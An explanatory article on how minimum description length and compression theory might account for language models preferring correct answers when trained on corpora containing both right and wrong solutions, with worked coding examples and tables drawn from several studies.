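# Minimum description length and compression as explanations of what language models learn from mixed-quality training data

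## The question, and how prediction becomes compression

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a statistical rule for choosing between explanations of data. It selects the explanation that allows the data to be written in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to write the explanation itself. Researchers have recently applied the principle to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to try to explain why models trained on text full of mistakes often give correct answers more weight than incorrect ones.

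Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, books and forum posts, which contain contradictory answers to the same questions. One page names Canberra as the capital of Australia and another names Sydney. One student expands 3(2x + 5) to 6x + 15 and another to 6x + 5. No label marks the right answer, and training rewards a model for predicting whatever text comes next, so it rewards correctly predicting a false statement as much as correctly predicting a true one. Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that without an explanation of why models filter out errors, nobody can predict when the filtering will fail.

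To test whether language models favor correct answers for reasons other than frequency, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on corpora in which each mathematical problem occurred exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with an unpredictable error. A model that merely reproduced those frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability it assigns to that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator can produce. Models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave it 59.0%, and in later runs on a related corpus, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave it between 54% and 57%. This preference is modest, and models below 86 million parameters did not show it on the first corpus. It also disappeared in nearly every test where the errors all followed one consistent false rule.

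That last result makes compression an attractive explanation, because a consistent rule can be described more briefly than a collection of unrelated mistakes. The first version of Krestnikov's paper treated compression as the cause. The latest version keeps it only as the motivation for the experiments, because two tests designed to show the mechanism turned out to measure something else. Whether some form of the idea still holds depends on exactly what it claims, and explaining that requires some coding theory.

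### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in Krestnikov's main experiments, single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really does come next and charges a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a token predicted with certainty costs nothing, a token at probability 1/2 costs 1, a token at 1/16 costs 4, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After each batch of text the program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The average of this penalty over the text is the cross-entropy:

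H(ρ, p) = E[ −Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here ρ is the process that actually produces the text, E is the average over texts from that process, xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the model's prediction. Software libraries usually take natural logarithms instead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that this changes the loss only by a constant factor.

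This formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose the question about Australia's capital is followed equally often by Canberra and by Sydney, and the surrounding text gives no hint which will follow. A model that assigns 1/2 to each has a loss of 1 bit per question. A model that assigns 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney has a loss of 0.15 bits on the Canberra pages and 3.32 on the Sydney pages, an average of 1.74. Reversing those probabilities to favor Sydney gives the same average. On these pages, the loss is lowest under frequency matching, which means giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training data.

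If the model prefers the correct answer, the cause must therefore be something other than the loss on that one question. It might be what the model has learned from other questions, or limits on how much it can store. The compression explanation uses both, because a rule already learned from other questions takes up no new storage.

### Why a loss is a code length

The step from predicting to compressing goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which works through a source that emits four letters: A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, and C and D with 1/8 each. A has the code word 0, B has 10, C has 110 and D has 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the digits into letters without separators. A message takes 1.75 bits per letter on average, compared with 2 for a plain code that uses two digits for each letter.

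Each code word in the example has a length equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of its letter's probability. That is the general definition of the code length of an item x under a predictor p:

L(x) = −log₂ p(x)

The saving depends on a good forecast. If the four letters were equally common, the same code would average 2.25 bits per letter and do worse than the plain one. Cross-entropy is the average code length when the code is built for one distribution and the text comes from another. It is lowest when the two distributions match. Shannon called this minimum the entropy of the source and proved that no code can do better on average.

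Code words with a whole number of digits suit probabilities such as 1/2 and 1/8, but language models produce probabilities like 0.59. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, handles these by encoding an entire message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works with a language model. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the model, and each divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible answer, as wide as that answer's probability. The sender then transmits just enough binary digits to identify the actual answer's segment.

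Given the prompt "7 × 8 =", a model might assign probability 1/2 to "56", 1/16 to "54" and the remaining 7/16 to everything else. We can then give "56" the interval from 0 to 1/2 and "54" the interval from 1/2 to 9/16.

- Every number in the lower half of the interval begins, in binary, with the digit 0 after the point. The single digit 0 therefore identifies "56", which costs one bit.
- Every number from 1/2 up to 9/16 begins with 1000. Those four digits identify "54", which costs four bits.

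If a second question follows, the sender and receiver divide the chosen stretch in proportion to the model's next forecast. An answer with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/16 leaves a stretch 1/32 wide, which five binary digits can identify. The logarithm appears because widths multiply while digit counts add. The receiver decodes by finding which stretch contains the number, reading off that answer, and dividing the stretch again. Rounding adds about one bit to the whole message, however long it is, so in a long text an answer with probability 0.59 adds about 0.76 bits.

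The total number of digits is the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, and that sum is the training loss. Delétang and colleagues therefore describe current language-model training as using a "maximum-compression objective". They also attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the specialised format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. These results concern whole collections of text, images and sound. A model could compress a corpus very well by predicting its false statements as accurately as its true ones, so good compression alone does not explain a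 preference for either.

### Counting the model as well

All the compression figures so far assume that the receiver already has the model. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compressor. When they included the parameters, at two bytes each, the figure rose to 1,408.9%, or about fourteen times the original size. Huang and colleagues left out the model's size, arguing that it becomes negligible when one model compresses enough text.

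MDL keeps it on the bill. In its earliest form the principle uses a two-part code, a description that first states a model M and then states the data D with that model's help:

L(M) + L(D|M)

MDL picks the model M that minimizes the number of bits needed to state M plus the number needed to encode the data D under M, −log₂ p(D|M). *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of a table of heights from which an object was dropped and the time each fall took. Instead of listing all the times, one can state the coefficients of Newton's quadratic law and, for each height, the small deviation of the measured time from the predicted one.

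Minimizing the sum avoids two opposite mistakes. A straight line through the points takes few bits to describe but leaves large deviations to encode. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points passes through every point and leaves no deviations, but its coefficients take up as much space as the data did. A fairly simple curve with small errors gives the smallest total.

### A thousand sums, stored two ways

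The same accounting applies to right and wrong answers. Suppose a sender has to transmit the answers to 1,000 addition problems, a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 511. The receiver already has the problems. Every answer lies between 0 and 1,022, so ten bits are enough for each, and sending the answers one by one takes 10,000 bits.

Alternatively, the sender can transmit a short program that adds two numbers. It might take, say, 200 bits, or 25 characters of eight bits each. If some answers in the table are wrong, with no discernible pattern, the program's correct answers won't match those entries, so the sender has to list them as exceptions. That takes ten bits for the number of exceptions, then ten bits for each exception's position and ten for the answer given in the table.

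| Wrong answers in the table | Entry by entry (bits) | Rule (bits) | Exceptions (bits) | Rule plus exceptions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200 | 410 | 610 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 200 | 8,010 | 8,210 |
| 490 | 10,000 | 200 | 9,810 | 10,010 |

With 20 errors, the rule shortens the description from 10,000 bits to 610. The rule's 200 bits, spread over the 980 correct answers, come to about a fifth of a bit each, while each wrong answer takes 20 bits, roughly a hundred times as many. At 490 errors the rule no longer shortens the description, though a more efficient way of listing the errors' positions would raise that threshold.

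The correct answers have a short description here because one rule generates all of them, not because they are correct. If every answer in the table were one too high, a program only a few characters longer ("add the numbers, then add one") would reproduce the false table with no exceptions. Grünwald stresses that MDL does not assume that any candidate model is true, and that favoring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not imply a belief that the world is simple. Shannon had likewise set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Calculating the description length takes more steps for a corpus that mixes true and false rules, because the description must also record which rule produced which answer.

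### Descriptions that never state the model

The 200 bits for the adding program depended on a choice of language, and a neural network has no such compact listing; stating its parameters one by one is what inflated the Llama figure. A prequential code avoids the problem by encoding each item with a model trained only on the items before it:

L_preq = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, and all earlier pairs of x and y)

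*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) presents compression by prediction as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the questions x, but only Alice has the answers y. They agree on an untrained network and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few answers with a uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per answer when there are K options. Both then train their copies of the network on those answers, and Alice uses the trained network to encode the next batch. They repeat these steps until Alice has sent all the answers. Bob ends up with the same network as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters.

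For the thousand sums without errors, suppose the network needs 50 examples before it can add. Alice sends 10 bits for each of those and, say, 0.1 bits for each of the other 950, which comes to 595 bits. This total includes the information needed to specify the model, because Alice sent extra bits while the network was still guessing badly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure this part as the regret, the prequential code length minus the code length that the fully trained network would give the same data. If that network needs 0.1 bits for each of the 1,000 sums, or 100 bits in all, the regret is 495 bits, which corresponds to L(M) in a two-part code. A network that picks up a regularity early has a short prequential code, however many parameters it has. The formulas don't show whether ordinary training tends to find short descriptions of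 either kind.

Kolmogorov complexity marks the theoretical limit for all such descriptions. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, with no limit on running time:

K(x) = min { length(q) : U(q) = x }

where U is a general-purpose computer and q ranges over its programs. Grünwald illustrates it with strings of 10,000 binary digits. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line loop prints it, and K is tiny. If the digits come from tosses of a fair coin, then almost certainly the shortest program is little more than a print command followed by the whole string. In between lies a string with four times as many 0s as 1s in otherwise random order. It has no rule that fixes each digit, but its lopsided proportions alone allow a description of about 7,200 bits.

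K is hard to use in practice because no program can compute it for every string and because it depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which is negligible for very long strings but can determine the result for short ones. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted families of models, such as polynomials, even though they will miss some regularities.

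Program length also yields a way of predicting. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed assigning prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the computer inputs that produce them. In the modern version that Delétang and colleagues set out, the predictor S averages the forecasts of all computable predictors q and gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Since the average includes the term for any particular q, S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x). Taking logarithms gives

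−log₂ S(x) ≤ ℓ(q) − log₂ q(x)

The right-hand side is a two-part code, with the bits for the predictor followed by the bits for the data given the predictor. This idealised learner never uses more bits than the best available two-part description, and it does so without choosing a single model.

### Where the ideas came from

In 1948 Shannon related code lengths to probabilities and estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what people write, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. Solomonoff applied the idea to inductive inference in 1964, and Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity during the same decade. Jorma Rissanen, who had helped invent arithmetic coding, drew on Kolmogorov's work to develop a usable statistical method. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) chose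 models of a time series, including the number of parameters, by how many digits it took to write down the observed series. Chris Wallace and co-workers had been developing a closely related method, minimum message length, since 1968 without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. The first MDL papers used only two-part codes; prequential codes and other one-part codes came later. Grünwald presented the theory in the 2004 tutorial and then in a 2007 textbook, which papers on neural networks, including Krestnikov's, now cite for the principle.

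### The hypothesis

The compression explanation of truth preference holds that training pushes a language model towards a short description of its corpus. On this hypothesis, correct answers add less to the description than scattered errors, because correct answers follow from a few shared rules while the model has to store scattered errors one at a time. If it is right, a model should favour the correct answer when the errors have no pattern, and lose that preference when the errors follow a rule about as short as the true one.

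## The cheapest description of a corpus that contains right and wrong answers

Take a corpus of 1,000 mathematical problems in which each problem occurs twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A sender has to transmit the 2,000 answers to a receiver who already has the problems. In an appendix to the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov divides the length of such a message into four costs:

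L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(S) + L(D | T₁, T₂, S)

T₁ is the system of rules behind the correct answers, and T₂ is the system, if any, behind the wrong ones. S, the source assignment, specifies which system produced each answer. D denotes the answers, and the last term counts the bits the receiver still needs after learning the rules and the sources. A correct answer adds nothing to that term, because the problem and T₁ determine the answer.

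Suppose that the correct rules take 500 bits. Right and wrong answers are equally common and nothing in the text gives a clue to which kind will follow, so the source assignment takes one bit per text, or 2,000 bits in all. (A message that exploited the pairing could manage with 1,000, since the second source in each pair follows from the first, but a model that predicts each text separately can't do this.) The remaining cost depends on how the wrong answers arose. Three cases are worth comparing:

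- The errors are random. Each wrong answer takes one of 12 possible forms, the average number in Krestnikov's first corpus. If the receiver can already list the forms, picking one out takes log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits.
- The errors are coherent. One false rule, also 500 bits long, produces every wrong answer, so the receiver can compute them all.
- Two false rules of 500 bits each compete, and a coin toss decides which of them applies to each problem. The receiver needs one more bit per wrong answer to learn how the coin fell.

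| Wrong answers | Correct rules | False rules | Source assignment | Answers given their source | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random among 12 forms | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,585 | 6,085 |
| One false rule | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Two false rules, chosen at random | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 |

The corpus with coherent errors has the shortest description, about half as long as the one with random errors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a model can store a repeating pattern once. Random errors contain no such pattern. With ten times as many problems, specifying the random errors would take about 35,850 bits, compared with 11,000 for the two competing rules and their coin tosses and still only 500 for the single false rule.

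However, a false rule takes 500 bits to state, so it shortens the description only if it saves more than that on the answers. Suppose its answers always fall among the 12 forms, so that the sender could instead treat them as random at 3.58 bits each. The single rule then shortens the description after 140 problems, and the pair of rules after about 390. Ten competing rules would take 5,000 bits to state and 3.32 bits per answer to choose between. That saves only 0.26 bits per answer over treating the answers as random, so the rules would shorten the description only after roughly 19,000 problems. In a corpus of 1,000 problems, an ideal learner would therefore treat the answers as random, even though each follows one of ten consistent rules.

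The figure of 500 bits is invented, and real figures are hard to obtain. Grünwald calls this simple two-part accounting "crude" MDL and argues that practical applications need a refined version. Yang and colleagues add that, for neural networks, the result depends on how precisely one writes down the parameters. Changing the figures would not remove the distinction between bits needed once per rule and bits needed for every answer.

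### The Compression–Consistency Principle

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Krestnikov based a hypothesis about trained models on this arithmetic, the Compression–Consistency Principle. According to this principle, the compression objective "tracks consistency rather than truth". Any consistent system of rules, true or false, would compress equally well, and a model would favor correct answers only where the wrong ones followed no consistent system. Krestnikov presented the principle as a way of organizing the results and didn't claim to have proved a mechanism.

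When errors are random, the minimum description length principle predicts a preference for the correct answer, because the description of the errors grows with every new problem while the correct rules stay the same length. When errors follow a coherent rule, it predicts that an ideal learner would have no preference, because the wrong rule is about as long and as frequent as the correct one. Increasing the model's size would not change this prediction.

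Several competing false rules should fall in between. Each rule is short, but if the false answer to each problem comes from one of N rules chosen at random, specifying which rule was used adds log₂ N bits per problem, which is zero bits for one rule, one for two and two for four. The preference for the correct answer should therefore return as soon as a second false rule appears, and strengthen as more are added.

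The principle also applies when right and wrong answers are not equally common. If the errors are coherent, only frequency can give either answer an advantage, so the model should follow the majority. The model should still favor the correct answer when errors are more common but random.

The first experiments seemed to confirm all four predictions, but they relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model scores the correct answer above one particular wrong answer. A model can do well on that measure without preferring correct answers.

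### The best code is a calibrated mixture

All four predictions depend on the same inference, from "these answers take more bits to describe" to "the model will give these answers less probability". We can check it by replacing the source labels with a single predictive model. Before each answer, let this model give a total probability s to the correct answer and 1 − s to all the wrong answers together. If it puts nothing on other strings, s is the family share, the correct answer's part of the probability that goes to the correct answer and all the wrong answers the error generator can produce. The average code length per text is then

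−½ log₂ s − ½ log₂(1 − s) + ½h

where h is the number of bits needed to pick out the particular wrong answer once it is clear that the answer is wrong. In the three corpora above, h is 3.58, 0 and 1.

Only the first two terms contain s, so the value of h doesn't affect the best s. As with the Canberra and Sydney pages, the sum of these two terms is smallest at s = ½, where it is exactly one bit, the same bit that the table lists for the source assignment. Random errors increase the number of bits needed to transmit the corpus, but a learner can't avoid the extra bits by predicting that errors will occur less often than they do.

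The value of h does affect how the false half of the probability is divided. With random errors, the best code gives the correct answer 0.5 and each of the 12 wrong forms about 0.042. With one false rule, the two answers get 0.5 each. With two false rules, the correct answer gets 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.25 each. With random errors or two false rules, the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 100% on pair accuracy.

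The same holds when the frequencies are unequal. If only 10% of the answers are correct and the errors are random, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.1 and each of the 12 wrong forms gets 0.9/12, or 0.075. The correct answer remains more probable than any single wrong form as long as it appears in more than one text in 13. If there is a single false rule and 40% of the answers are correct, the false answer is more probable in every comparison, at 0.6 to 0.4. Frequency matching therefore reproduces all four predictions of the Compression–Consistency Principle, as long as the test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Only the family share can reveal a preference, and for an ideal predictor of a 50/50 corpus it is 0.5 regardless of the type of error.

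Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models reached a family share of 0.59, which makes the code slightly longer. Identifying an answer as correct then takes 0.76 bits instead of one, and identifying it as wrong takes 1.29. The average rises from one bit per answer to about 1.024.

Ordinary training should reduce a mismatch of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider all the answers to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply the probabilities of these answers by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. If the group had more probability than its frequency in the training text, a factor slightly below one reduces the loss, and the slope of the loss at a factor of one equals the size of the mismatch. In the corpus with random errors, a threshold of 0.1 would select the correct answers. A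 model that gives them 0.59 has a mismatch of 0.09, so it has not reached a minimum of the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that any class of models flexible enough to approximate this adjustment should end up with little mismatch. They assume error-free training text elsewhere in the paper, but this step works equally well when the corpus contains errors.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) suggests that networks trained on contradictory text can leave some probability on competing answers, as the calibrated mixture requires, instead of settling on one. Pham and colleagues continued the training of four language models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the university they attended. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they tracked the entropy of the predicted answer, a measure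 of the model's uncertainty, through the network's successive layers. In the last few layers it rose towards 1, whereas in a version trained on only one biography per person it continued towards 0. The other three models showed the same pattern, which Pham and colleagues interpret as probability shifting onto competing answers. The compression explanation predicts a tie here too, because neither university follows from a rule, but these entropy figures don't show how evenly the two answers divide the probability.

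A true preference for correct answers therefore doesn't follow from the number of bits needed to encode the data. It has to come from the number of bits needed to describe the model, from limited capacity or from incomplete learning.

### What a shorter model would have to save

Under MDL, a model that predicts slightly worse can still win if it is shorter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the quantity that an ideal learner minimizes as

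L(p) + N · D(p* ‖ p)

L(p) is the length of the model p, and N is the number of answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per answer from using p instead of the true distribution p*. The first term is fixed, while the second grows in proportion to N. For a family share of 0.59 on a 50/50 corpus, D is the 0.024 bits calculated above if the model is otherwise exact. Such a model has to be at least 0.024N bits shorter than the calibrated one for its total description to be as short.

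The table gives this minimum for corpora of different sizes. Krestnikov's first corpus had 5,000 problems and so 10,000 answers. The last column shows how large a preference a fixed saving of 238 bits could support.

| Answers in the corpus | Saving needed for a share of 0.59 (bits) | Highest share that a saving of 238 bits supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 0.59 |
| 40,000 | 950 | 0.545 |
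| 1,000,000 | 23,758 | 0.509 |

At 16 bits per parameter, a saving of 238 bits corresponds to only about 15 of the 86 million parameters, so the model's description length could easily be large enough to matter. The difficulty is explaining why the shorter model should be the one that underestimates errors. In the four-term description, the share is a single number, and "one half" takes no more bits to write than "0.59".

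Simplifying a model can create a preference indirectly, though. Krestnikov's random errors enter at a random step of a worked solution. Suppose every solution has five steps and half go wrong, with the error equally likely at each step. The chance of an error at the first step is 10%. Among solutions that have been right so far, the chance rises at each step and reaches 16.7% at the fifth. An exact model needs all five rates, while a simpler model uses one rate throughout, for which the best value is 12.5%. The simpler model gives the fully correct solution a probability of 0.875⁵, or 0.513, slightly above the true value of 0.5.

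The simpler model needs about 0.013 more bits per text but leaves out four numbers. If each number takes ten bits, the simpler model gives the shorter total for any corpus of up to about 3,000 texts, and an ideal learner would then favor correct answers slightly. In a larger corpus, the exact model gives the shorter total and the correct answer's share returns to 0.5. But the direction of the effect depends on where the errors fall. If they came at the second step on average instead of the third, the best single rate would give the correct solution a share of only 0.46. Explaining a preference for correct answers by model length would require evidence that the simplifications networks actually make usually favor the correct answer.

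Marty and colleagues have evidence that the number of bits needed to describe a model influences what networks learn. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using images in which a color and a watermark also helped to predict the label. They used prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a model that relies on each feature, then calculated the number of training images at which the shortest total description would switch from one feature to another. These predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points at which trained networks switched features. However, the competing models in that study used entirely different features. In a contradictory corpus, the calibrated model and the biased one may both contain the correct rules and differ only in how much weight they give to errors.

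Their formula also reverses one part of the Compression–Consistency Principle. In March, Krestnikov reasoned that a larger corpus favors the correct answers because the description of random errors keeps growing. But that growth is in the data term, and every model has to encode those errors. A fixed saving in model length matters less as the corpus grows, so an ideal learner's preference based on model length should shrink.

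### Limited capacity and incomplete learning

A network may also be too small to represent the best code. Having room for the correct rules but not for thousands of unrelated errors doesn't by itself change how it divides probability between correct and wrong answers. A network that has memorized the wrong answer to a training problem gives that answer a probability of 0.5, while one that hasn't can spread the same 0.5 over the 12 forms a wrong answer can take. In both cases the correct answer gets the other 0.5.

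The capacity limit would produce a preference only if it kept the network from giving errors their full weight as a group but still let it work out the correct answer. One possibility is that the network models the errors inaccurately and wastes probability on strings that the error generator never produces. If it gives the correct answer 0.5, the real wrong forms 0.35 and impossible strings 0.15, the family share is 0.59, because the measure ignores the impossible strings. The correct answer's own probability would not have risen. This is also an inefficient way to reach 0.59, since it adds about 0.26 bits per text.

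Capacity limits don't generally favor correct answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. The results from Krestnikov's first corpus also fit poorly with a simple capacity explanation. A shortage of capacity should be most severe in the smallest models, yet the preference appeared only at 86 million parameters. Capacity could still explain this if the smaller models were unable to apply the correct rules reliably. The preference would then depend on an intermediate range of sizes, in which models are large enough to apply the correct rules but too small to represent the errors accurately.

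Incomplete learning could have a similar effect in a network with ample capacity, if the network learned the correct rules before the full weight of the errors and training stopped in between. Marty and colleagues describe models at such intermediate stages as simpler but worse at prediction, because they have absorbed less of the structure in the data. The remaining incentive to improve would be weak, since an excess of 0.024 bits in a 100-character solution is 0.00024 bits per character, which training could easily leave uncorrected.

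Incomplete learning can also reduce the correct answer's share, because a network that predicts imprecisely spreads probability over wrong answers. In one of Krestnikov's checks, models trained on uncorrupted Wikipedia paragraphs gave the original name at most 5.6% of the probability when it competed with an average of 2,764 substitutes, whereas a perfect model would have given it nearly all. This effect should be much smaller with only 12 wrong forms, but it still works against the preference for correct answers that incomplete learning would have to explain.

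Krestnikov's learning curves level off by step 3,000 to 4,000 of 5,000, but this doesn't establish that learning was complete, because they track pair accuracy, which can stay constant while the family share drifts towards 0.5. Learning may also be incomplete in the later models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, which were trained on less than half of their corpus. Continuing to train on new problems from the same generator would be a more direct test. If the preference came from incomplete learning or from a fixed reduction in model length, the family share should fall towards 0.5 as the new problems accumulate, whereas a preference caused by limited capacity could persist.

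## Whether training a neural network minimises description length

A shorter model has an advantage under MDL only because the principle counts the model's own bits. The training loss doesn't count them. It is only the data term of the two-part code, and it comes out the same whether the model's parameters take ten bits to write down or ten trillion. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that a learner that also valued simplicity would minimize

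K(p_θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(d)

where d ranges over the training items and K(p_θ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model with parameters θ. Developers often add mild penalties such as weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, but Elmoznino and colleagues regard these as indirect and rough ways of penalizing complexity.

The two objectives can rank models in opposite orders, as the Wikipedia test by Delétang and colleagues shows for models of very different sizes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, both without the model's parameters and with them included at two bytes each.

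| Model | Parameters | Without the model (%) | With the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 3.2 million | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 1 billion | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 7 billion | 10.2 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The smallest model gives by far the shortest total description length, although the largest has the lowest loss. The smallest model also had an advantage, because Delétang and colleagues had trained it on the first tenth of the same text. If these rates held for longer texts, the largest model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, would give a shorter total than the small transformer only for texts longer than about 1.6 terabytes.

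Two bytes per parameter can greatly overstate how complicated a trained network is, though. A program that adds two numbers is still simple if someone pads the file with a million unused lines. The question is whether training tends to find functions with short descriptions, even though the loss doesn't reward short descriptions. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones.

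### Why random parameters favor simple functions

One argument that training implicitly penalises complexity relies on the fact that many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that a disproportionately large share of settings produce simple functions, so even a network with random parameters will probably compute a simple one.

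*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument with Boolean functions, which take a row of yes/no inputs and return yes or no. With seven inputs there are 128 possible rows, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Nearly all of them have no pattern and take about 128 bits to describe. At most 2²⁰ have a 20-bit description, because there are only 2²⁰ programs of that length. If every function were equally likely, a learner choosing among those that fit its training examples would almost always pick one without a pattern and do no better than chance on the rows it hadn't seen.

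A strong enough bias towards simple functions can offset the greater number of complex ones. Roughly 2^k functions have a description of k bits. If random parameters produce each of them with a probability of about 2^(−k), the total probability of the k-bit functions is about the same for every k, so complex functions no longer dominate merely because there are more of them. Mingard and colleagues report that the bias in their networks counteracts the growth in the number of functions in this way.

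A bias of this form is equivalent to a charge for the model. Suppose a learner picks the function f with the highest value of P(f) · P(D|f), where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f and D is the training data. That is the same as minimizing

−log₂ P(f) − log₂ P(D|f)

If P(f) is about 2^(−k), the first term is k bits, and the sum is a two-part code.

Training doesn't pick parameters at random, so Mingard and colleagues also checked whether it reaches the functions this reasoning predicts. They combined the probabilities under random parameters with an estimate of how well functions fit the data. This accurately predicted the functions that networks reached through stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of parameters. They also moved the networks between an ordered regime, in which similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and a chaotic one, in which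 small differences grow from layer to layer. This changes the probability of each function, so the bias depends on the network's setup.

Boolean functions are very different from text. In a corpus of arithmetic, a similar bias would favor a rule for adding over a table of memorized sums, but it would only slightly favor "add the numbers" over "add the numbers, then add one".

### Description length as speed of learning

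Nobody can compute P(f) directly for a large network, so researchers usually estimate description length with prequential codes. Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of two standard image datasets to someone who already has the images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs. Both have ten classes, so encoding each label with a uniform guess takes 3.32 bits.

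| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, with a compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential figures include the model's description length and are about 0.07 bits per digit and 0.91 bits per photograph. Ordinary training had therefore found networks with short descriptions, despite their many parameters. The variational codes came from networks trained with an explicit penalty on the information in their parameters. These codes were two to six times as long as the prequential ones, and the networks classified new images less accurately. Blier and Ollivier had not expected this and did not settle on an explanation.

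The table also shows how strongly the answer depends on the code. When a network that classifies photographs well is used to encode their labels, the description is thousands of times longer than the labels under one code and about a quarter of their length under another. A short description proves that the labels can be compressed, but a long one may only mean that the code is inefficient.

Prequential codes are efficient because they measure a model's length by how quickly a network learns it. On a graph of loss against number of examples, the regret is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Description length in this sense therefore depends on the learner as well as the rule. In the example of the thousand sums, a network that needed 500 examples instead of 50 would have a regret of 4,950 bits instead of 495, even though the finished network would compute the same function.

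Poor early predictions can keep a network's total description length high even after its predictions improve. One of Blier and Ollivier's larger networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total description length fell below that of guessing only after 5,000.

The digit experiment by Marty and colleagues relies on the same idea. To find the length of the color rule, they shuffled the digit shapes and watermarks across the images, so that only color was informative, and measured how quickly a network learned from it. The loss on fresh images gave the number of bits that each rule wastes per label. A short rule A and a longer but more accurate rule B have equal totals when the number of images is

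N = (L_B − L_A) / (D_A − D_B)

where L is the length of a rule and D the bits it wastes per label. If the color rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and the shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1, the shape rule gives the shorter total once there are more than 2,500 images.

Marty and colleagues then trained new networks on sets of different sizes and scrambled one feature at a time in the test images to see which one the networks relied on most. In one setup, networks relied on color when trained on few images and on the shape of the digit when trained on many. In another, the watermark was the best clue, but using it meant memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns. These networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. The theory predicts that the switch requires more images when the bank is larger. The correlation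 of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points covers all these variations. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor in the theory stops using one feature completely when it starts using the next.

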